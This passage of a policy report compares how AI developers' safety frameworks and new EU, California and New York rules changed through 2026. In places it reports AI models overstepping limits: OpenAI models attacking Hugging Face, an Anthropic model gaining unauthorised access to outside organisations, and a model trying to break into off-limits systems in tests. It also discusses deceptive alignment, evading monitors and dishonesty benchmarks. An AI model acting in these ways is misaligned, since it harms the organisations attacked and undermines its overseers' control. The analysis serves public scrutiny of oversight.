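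It is hard to show that any of this broke the framework. Version 2 requires safeguards against a misbehaving High model before "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment. The framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. OpenAI also promises to investigate reports of noncompliance, but the employees may have complained about poor security without alleging a breach of the framework. The incident showed that the framework does little to contain High models while OpenAI is still training and testing them.

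OpenAI's preparedness team did much of the original work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and the company replied that the team still exists. The beta gave the team its own duties, including the monthly reports. Version 2 assigns oversight to the Safety Advisory Group and does not mention the team, so even abolishing the team entirely would leave the current promises intact.

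### Astra, the first Critical model

Astra was the first test of the framework's strictest rule. Under version 2, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

- After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training, for two weeks.
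- On 7 August, the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements, but let other work continue.
- On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- On 28 August it restarted that run.
- On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer.
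- On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records.

OpenAI took steps beyond publishing a document. It delayed a flagship model and wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". It also added monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, and limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in any of the August posts or the 1 September announcement.

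It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the halt rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development as the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt", and some work on Astra never stopped. OpenAI could answer that the rule applies only until it has specified the safeguards, and that it announced a list of controls on the day it raised the alarm. On that reading, a company can meet the halt rule just by listing safeguards, although version 2 separately requires that the safeguards then reduce the risk enough during development, which OpenAI judged for itself.

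The company had also written in version 2 that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model became Critical. It then released Astra, a Critical model, while it was still preparing the update. "Expect" is on the second rung of Zhu's ladder, so the statement was not a firm promise. But the public had no written standard for Critical models against which to compare Astra's safeguards.

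OpenAI has since held back another model. The Chinese news site Phoenix (2026) reported that by the end of September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced system and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Basu reported that Altman also delayed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

### The six questions applied

| Question | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
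|---|---|---|
| Models and risks | Models in training and before release; cyber, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy | Mainly new deployments, including major internal agents; biology and chemistry, cyber, self-improvement |
| Trigger | A score on four levels; new tests when effective compute more than doubles | High or Critical; tests before deployment |
| Required action | No release above medium and no further development above high, after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk before releasing a High model or developing a Critical one |
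| Verb and exceptions | Mostly "only" and "will"; safety work exempt | Mostly "require" and "halt"; competitor clause |
| Who decides and checks | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule; outside audits promised | The same decision-maker; the board can overrule; outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible |
| Changing the text | Internal process; no public notice required | Internal process; yearly review; no public notice required |

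The chief executive has always made the final decision, and in both versions the company's leaders can act without the Safety Advisory Group. In 2025 OpenAI mostly gave up commitments that others could have used to dispute that decision: a fixed risk level for release, a testing schedule and a promised audit. It also added duties covering internal use and misbehaving models, which the beta barely addressed, and the events of 2026 suggest that these were the right dangers to add.

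## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its framework in May 2024, five months after OpenAI's beta. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. All three companies have since revised their frameworks at least twice.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

In version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the capability thresholds are called critical capability levels, or CCLs. To set one, Google works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. The first version had seven CCLs in four areas:

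- Autonomy: the model can acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware.
- Biology: it can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, or help an expert develop a new one.
- Cyberattack: it can fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations, or enable an amateur to carry out a severe attack.
- AI research: it can greatly speed up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or can automate research fully at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

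Google planned "early warning evaluations" that would flag a model before it reached a critical capability level. It was "aiming" to run them each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's first policy had a similar schedule, but it required testing at each fourfold increase in compute and worded the commitment more firmly. Google dropped both numbers in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) and said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly".

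Later versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* state more definitely when an assessment is due. Under version 3.1 (2026), Google assesses every new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It also assesses later versions of the model if their new abilities could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. Outsiders can at least ask whether Google assessed a model before launching it. The rule is less helpful when a model becomes dangerous months before anyone outside the company uses it.

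The thresholds have become harder to check. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, one cyber threshold was a tenfold cut in the resources needed for a high-impact attack. In version 3.0 (September 2025), the threshold is only that the model gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The framework's example of faster AI research changed from tripling the pace of algorithmic progress to doubling the overall rate of progress, and was then removed.

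Google also changed the research threshold. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, but since version 3.0 the threshold has covered only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model therefore can't reach it until the acceleration has already happened. Google argues that nobody else is likely to put much more effort into such acceleration than it does, so it can learn from its own rate of progress. That is a sensible way to measure the ability, but it leaves less time to prepare safeguards. How much time is left depends largely on the alert thresholds that Google sets below each CCL, and Google does not publish their values in the framework.

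### The security levels

Version 1.0 had five security levels, from ordinary industry practice to systems in which almost no human can reach the model weights. Google did not specify which level each CCL required until version 2.0, when it also replaced its own scale with RAND's. RAND defines its five levels by the attackers they should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5.

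| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | 2 | 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Level 2 looks low for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. Google argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. This argument has the same gap as Anthropic's reasoning about insiders, because a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them. For cyberattacks, Google expects AI to help defenders too, and does not think tighter security would be worth the harm to innovation.

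Google added Level 2+ itself, to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The level may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic, by contrast, had excluded more insiders from the threats its standard covers in May 2025. Google calls all these levels recommendations for the whole field, and it commits to RAND's general goals rather than the concrete measures in RAND's report.

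### From a hold to an acceptance test

In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a model triggered the early warnings before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Either measure had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security.

In version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold until adequate safeguards are available. This wording moved the commitment from the top of Zhu's ranking of verbs to the third level.

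Version 3.0 does not mention a hold at all. Google instead lists the conditions under which it will deem a model's risk acceptable. Suppose a model crosses the biological weapons threshold. Google must judge that its safeguards against misuse are good enough, but only for external release, so a lack of them does not stop development. The condition on security applies to development as well, and Google can meet it in any of three ways:

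1. It reaches the recommended security level.
2. It judges a different level adequate, for instance because the security matches what protects other models with similar capabilities.
3. It judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

It follows that Google should not continue if none of these conditions holds, which may be why METR still counted Google in December 2025 among the companies with conditions for halting development. But version 3.0 introduced the conditions with "if, for example", so Google could have accepted a risk on some other ground. Version 3.1 strengthens the text by deleting "for example", though Google's list of changes does not specifically mention this.

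Google loosened a different promise in the same revision. In version 3.0, Google said it would update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it says only that it will review the framework.

### Wording about other developers

Version 2.0 of Google's framework had the broadest competitor clause of any leading developer. Under it, Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google attached no conditions to this clause, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, whose conditions included public acknowledgement.

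Google argued that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer applies them. This is fairly persuasive for security. If two companies have equally dangerous models and only one guards its weights well, a thief can steal the other's. The argument is weaker as a reason to do less, since each well-protected model still gives thieves one fewer target.

Google removed the clause in version 3.0 but let rivals' models influence its ordinary decisions. When it decides whether safeguards against misuse are sufficient, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google writes, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It may also lower the recommended security for a model no more capable than others on the market. Version 2.0 allowed this only if those other models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed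 to severe risks". Since version 3.0, they need only have weaker security.

The new wording is narrower than the old clause, and Google does not list rivals' models among the factors for deployment safeguards against automated research. But Google could apply the new wording at every release without telling anyone, much as OpenAI can with its "baseline risk" requirement.

### Manipulation and misalignment

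In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3.0 as an expansion of the risks covered. The main addition was harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. A model crosses this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory but has kept it in version 3.1 with a security level attached, so it now has a duty in this area that OpenAI does not.

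Google had first addressed misalignment in version 2.0, under the name "deceptive alignment", meaning that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. It defined two levels:

- Level 1: the model understands its situation well enough, and is good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control. The response was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.
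- Level 2: the model could do this even while monitored. Google had no response yet and said it was researching one.

In version 3.0, Google described the section on misaligned models as "illustrative only" and attached no conditions for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 made level 1 one of two "tracked capability levels", a new type of threshold for harm that is "significant" but less than severe. Google will periodically assess the risk from a model that reaches level 1, including the risk from internal use, and will add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. This is the framework's first rule on misaligned models. Version 3.1 also removed level 2, the threshold for models that monitoring cannot catch, but Google did not list the removal among the changes.

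A GovAI researcher's post, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the earlier thresholds and stronger security. It criticises the misalignment threshold as vague, because Google does not say which tests would show that a model had reached it. It also criticises the new governance section for not specifying who can block a release. Version 2.0 was more informative on this point, naming three internal councils that might approve a response plan. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's own list that July.

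### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it reports a model's tests and limitations. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety internally, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April and a more detailed one later that month. Critics complained that the first card contained too little information to judge the model's risks.

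In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing a model card, so the delay alone is hard to call a breach. The 2023 White House commitments are a better basis for complaint, since Google had promised a report for each significant new public release. Google could argue that an experimental release was not a full one, but the public was already using the model.

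The label also mattered under the framework. Version 2.0, then in force, required an internal review before "general availability" of any model that had reached a CCL. A footnote defined this as public deployment "intended for production use" without significant restrictions. Google could therefore have released such a model to the public as an experiment without the review. There is no sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a CCL, and Google closed this gap in version 3.0 by extending the review to external deployments in general.

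### Meta and the promise to stop

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025. It starts from outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, or the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta then asks how far a model would help someone bring one of these about, and assigns it to one of three levels:

- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta stops development and limits access to a small number of experts.
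- High: the model gives significant help but does not enable the whole scenario. Meta does not release it until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.
- Moderate: the model gives no significant help. Meta may release it with appropriate safeguards.

Meta's "stop development" is a plainer instruction than anything in Google's framework, but the threshold for it is very high. The word "uniquely" makes it a test of marginal risk, because a model doesn't qualify if a rival's model would enable the attack just as well. Meta also promised to protect a critical model from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

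The framework was especially important for Meta because the company had released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. After releasing a model's weights, Meta cannot monitor how people use the model, cut off a malicious user or withdraw the model after a mistake. Meta applied the same thresholds to open releases as to others. It promised to assess whether a model would stay within them under the planned method of release, taking into account the tools that an attacker could add.

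In principle this makes the standard stricter for open models. Filters might reduce the risk to moderate for a model with high-level biological knowledge that is available only through Meta's own service. Those filters would no longer offer protection once Meta published the weights, so Meta would have to remove the knowledge from the model or keep the model closed. Google's acceptance test is more permissive on this point, since Google can waive its security recommendation when it thinks openness is worth the risk.

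Meta issued version 1.1 of its framework on 14 July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). It replaced that framework in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous", and a safety and preparedness report on Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights, Fortune (2026) reported, so the difficulties with open weights did not arise for the first flagship model under the new framework.

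The successor is longer and covers more risks, which partly supports Meta's description. The switch to "Deploy with mitigations" for a high risk counts against it. This change may be smaller than it looks, because the original also allowed release once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. But the default is now to deploy, whereas the old instruction was to withhold the model unless the safeguards worked.

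Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, despite its weaker pause pledge. The latest known version of Meta's framework is from April 2026.

All of these decisions depend on Meta's own tests, and its record on reporting results is mixed. Fortune noted that Meta had manipulated a model's published benchmark results to make it look more capable than the version most users got. In safety tests, a company would normally have the opposite incentive, to make its model look less capable, but the episode still shows why it matters whether the company releases the same model it tested.

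### xAI's draft and its missed date

On 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft that mostly described what the company might do. It listed benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with thresholds such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI promised a final version within three months, and repeated that promise when it reissued the draft on 20 February (xAI, 2025). As Çelebi reported, xAI missed the first deadline of 10 May. It also missed the later one.

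In July xAI released its new flagship, Grok 4, without a safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The draft framework would not have applied to Grok 4 anyway, because it covered only "future models not currently in development", and xAI later disclosed that Grok 4 had begun training around September 2024. In its first six months, the framework therefore placed no duties on xAI's best-known models.

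The finished framework that xAI (2025) issued on 20 August applied to current models, which was a real improvement. It also had two definite numbers where the draft had placeholders. But several of the surrounding promises had become weaker:

- In the draft, safeguards were adequate "only if" the model's benchmark results were within the thresholds. In August, the need for some safeguards "may depend" on the results.
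- In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat. In August, it "may notify" them if it determines that this is warranted.
- In the draft, xAI would allow vetted users such as safety auditors to get answers to dangerous requests. In August, the examples also included large business customers under contract.

Both texts also said that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark. This would allow the release of a model that had clearly missed any of the numerical thresholds.

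### What the two numbers measure

The first number concerns biological and chemical weapons. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test bears directly on the risk because it measures whether the model gives out information that xAI wants to withhold.

The limit is still fairly loose. Suppose a model answers 5 percent of such questions, and each rewording of a refused question has an independent 5 percent chance of success. After 14 attempts, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but a patient user could succeed more often than 5 percent of the time. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test, because xAI has not published the questions.

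The second number concerns loss of control. xAI required a "dishonesty rate" below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. In the test, a model first answers a neutrally worded question, which is used to establish what it believes, and then answers again under pressure to lie. The second answer counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. The February draft had given "<50%" as an example threshold, and xAI adopted it unchanged.

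A limit this high is hard to justify, and xAI gave no argument for it in either text. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) points out that MASK does not address a model that secretly pursues its own goals while generally behaving well. A stricter limit would not fix this larger problem, because such a model could tell the truth throughout the test if lying there would gain it nothing. Honesty under pressure has some relevance, since people cannot easily supervise a model that lies to them, but a good score is weak evidence that they could correct or shut down the model. xAI itself acknowledged that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

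### The numbers disappear

xAI kept both numbers in the version dated 30 December 2025 (xAI, 2025). It replaced its own definition of a catastrophe with the one in a new California law and added a review, before extensive internal use, of risks such as "oversight evasion".

The latest known version of xAI's framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, contains neither number (xAI, 2026). It refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without specifying them, and it no longer names the benchmarks xAI uses. xAI also removed the section on public transparency, which had made only a weak promise by listing results that the company "may publish".

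Other parts of the new text are stronger. xAI now treats cyberattack and harmful manipulation as separate risk areas. In 2025 it relied on basic refusals for cyberattack because its models were less capable than human professionals, but it now says frontier models already give attackers meaningful help. It promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also dropped the passage about benefits outweighing risks, and wrote that it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if the risks "are determined to be acceptable".

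That is the firmest sentence in any of xAI's frameworks, and unlike the two numbers, it covers development. However, xAI decides what is acceptable by criteria it does not state, so nobody outside the company can show that a model breaches the June text. Under the August text, an outsider with access to Grok could have run MASK and shown that the model failed.

### When the safeguards are not ready

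The three companies' answers differed most in their first versions.

| Company | First version | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Hold deployment or development, or add protocols that achieve the same protection | No explicit hold; release needs an internal finding of acceptable risk, and development needs security that Google judges adequate |
| Meta | Critical risk: stop development. High risk: do not release | High risk: deploy with mitigations |
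| xAI | Safeguards count as adequate only within thresholds, though benefits may outweigh risks | No development, sale or use unless xAI determines that the risks are acceptable |

Meta's original framework was the clearest about stopping development, but its threshold was the hardest to reach. Google's original commitment could have applied earlier, because it took effect when a model triggered a warning test. xAI's draft had no rule about development. Researchers at Google or Meta could once have cited an instruction to stop or hold work. A researcher at Google or xAI would now have to persuade the company that a risk was unacceptable.

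### What later entrants copied

Conditions for halting both development and deployment are the most demanding part of these frameworks. The first three companies all included them, but METR's lists showed that only three of the nine that followed did. The later companies did mostly copy the general structure, in which a company names a danger, tests for it and adds safeguards.

Anthropic began with a fixed testing schedule, Google adopted a looser one and abandoned it nine months later, and neither xAI's draft nor its August framework included one. Language about competitors spread more easily than testing schedules did, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all adding it within six months. The companies may have added it independently, since they faced the same commercial pressure.

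xAI's 2026 text shows better evidence of direct borrowing, repeating several of Google's sentences almost word for word. Google wrote that "we may change our approach over time as we gain experience", and xAI added only "further" before "experience". The two companies' descriptions of manipulation risk are also nearly identical, though xAI attributes its terminology to a European code of practice. xAI did not adopt Google's named capability thresholds, the security level attached to each, or the requirement for a written safety case when a model reaches one.

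## Laws of 2025 that require published frameworks

xAI's promise to proceed only if a model's risks "are determined to be acceptable" closely follows a sentence in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. xAI said in July 2025 that it would sign the Code's safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). By the end of that year, California and New York had also enacted laws on safety frameworks, so some of what companies had promised voluntarily was becoming a legal duty.

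The European entries below come from Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' safety chapter (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The information on fines comes from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The state entries come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
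|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What they publish | A summary of the framework, if necessary; the AI Office gets the full text | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same |
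| Must they follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If they change it | Changelog with reasons; new text to the AI Office within five business days | New text and a justification, in public, within 30 days | The same |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
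| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the most advanced models on the European market. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Code gives companies one way to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not adopt the Code has to show compliance by other means. Signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

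Much of the safety chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks, but it is stricter. A signatory must define measurable tiers for each main risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and forecast when a model will reach the next tier. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. At least once a year after release, it must check whether it followed its own framework and record any failures. If its model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" and would improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

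The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral, for example, signed the Code but had not published a framework as of July 2026, though it may have given one to the AI Office privately.

The Code also has its own marginal-risk provision, which exempts a model from the security requirements if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

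The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Act still applies to Meta.

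Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eight signed the whole Code and xAI signed one chapter. The other eleven, including Nvidia, Samsung and the three Chinese developers, are not on the Commission's list.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature built its law on the voluntary frameworks. It found that the major developers had made them an industry best practice, but that not all companies reported enough to protect the public. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from internal use.

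SB 53 lets the company decide what to promise under each heading. It does not set a threshold or a minimum level of protection, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model.

The law covers smaller disasters than some frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

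SB 53 also limits one argument from marginal risk. A company can disregard the danger from information its model gives out only if the same information is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook rather than a rival's chatbot.

California's law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

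Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Under the EU's rules, a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closest to writing into law the promise to withhold a dangerous model. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill, archived by AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), that prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A court would have resolved any dispute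 between a company and the state over whether a risk was unreasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She had objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection is fair, because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe precisely enough to predict what risk a court would consider unreasonable. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness, as in negligence cases, and the state could have clarified the ban without deleting it.

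The amended RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, has no ban on deployment. It cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. It also drops the requirement to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

New York's amended act is mostly California's law with a few stricter provisions. Companies must describe their practices "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so it could tighten the reporting requirements without a new statute. However, the act has no equivalent of California's protections for employees.

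### Federal attempts to override state law

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

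An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would need to win in court or Congress would need to pass a law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter for companies that sell to the military.

### What became of the Seoul promises

| Promise at Seoul | EU Code | California and New York |
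|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Full assessment before release, lighter tests throughout | Publish a summary of assessments with each new model |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Measurable tiers, with reasons | Describe the thresholds the company uses |
| Explain the safeguards | For each tier | In the framework |
| Do not develop or deploy if risks stay too high | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable | No such duty |
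| Keep investing in risk management | "Appropriate" staff, money and computing power | No such duty |
| Publish the framework | Summary, if necessary | Full text, with limited redactions |
| Explain the role of outsiders | In reports to the AI Office | In the framework and in model reports |
| Explain changes publicly | Reasons go to the AI Office | Public justification within 30 days |

The laws strengthened the promise to publish a framework the most. A company that missed the Seoul deadline faced only criticism, but California can now fine a large developer that has no public framework. The duty to justify changes could also matter. Zhu found no explanation of the changes in xAI's framework. If the June 2026 revision, which removed both of xAI's numerical limits, also lacks an explanation, xAI may have violated SB 53, even though the law allows it to remove the limits.

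Only the Code turned the promise not to develop or deploy into a duty, and it did so in a qualified form. A signatory still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as companies did at Seoul, but must now justify them to a regulator. The regulator can demand documents, test the model and require corrective measures, which under the AI Act can include withdrawing the model from the market. Meta and other companies that did not sign have no specific duty to stop, though the regulator has the same powers over their models.

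Under California's SB 53, a pause commitment is enforceable if a company includes it in its framework, but the company can also remove it. Suppose a framework requires a pause when a model scores above 20 percent on a test, and a new model scores 30 percent. Releasing the model would violate the law. But the company could first raise the limit to 40 percent, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and release the model legally. The law does not require advance notice of the change or set a standard for the justification.

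### Complaints and enforcement

In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3 Codex High in cybersecurity, and its framework calls for safeguards against model misbehavior at that level. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

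That reading is hard to reconcile with the framework, which lists long-range autonomy separately as a research category. Still, the dispute shows that an enforcement case could depend heavily on how a company worded its own framework.

In Europe, the AI Office could engage with companies only informally until 2 August 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

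In October, Euronews reported that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

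These requests are not findings that either company broke the law. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It may be difficult to apply because it mainly regulates models on the European market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The European Commission has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, so any fines may take a long time.

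The Hugging Face attack would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California's law. The law's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Code's five-day rule covers serious cyberattacks whether or not anyone is hurt.

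### A floor under the promises, or a reason to be vague

These laws can be seen as setting minimum requirements. Companies can still revise their frameworks, but the large ones can no longer go without one, ignore it or change it without giving reasons. The European requirements also cover some of the frameworks' content. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but the Code it signed a few months later lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. xAI probably included its sentence about acceptable risk because of the Code.

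The laws' minimum requirements may still be too low to prevent much harm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code, with some material from SB 53 and existing company policies. METR wrote that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". It also warned that the template might not fully comply with the rules, so METR's statement is only weak evidence about what the laws would allow.

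The opposing argument is that the state laws penalise precision. A company that promises to pause at a score of 20 percent can be fined for continuing at 21, but it is very hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise companies to use vague wording. OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3 Codex dispute shows the advantage of ambiguity, and xAI removed the two numbers from its framework six months after SB 53 took effect.

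The timing counts against this explanation for most of the weakening so far. Before any of these instruments was final, Anthropic dropped its fixed testing buffer in October 2024, Google dropped its testing intervals in February 2025, and OpenAI dropped its fixed risk level for release in April 2025. A $1 million fine is also a weak reason for a large developer to rewrite its policy, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general might be a stronger one.

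The argument is also weaker against the Code, which requires measurable risk tiers. But companies can give the details to the AI Office and publish only a summary, so the public version of a framework could become vaguer even as the regulator's version becomes more precise. xAI's June 2026 text, which mentions risk tiers without specifying them, is consistent with this.

The laws have therefore probably set a minimum standard for disclosure and, in Europe, for risk assessment. In California and New York, they give companies little reason to make precise promises and some reason to avoid them.

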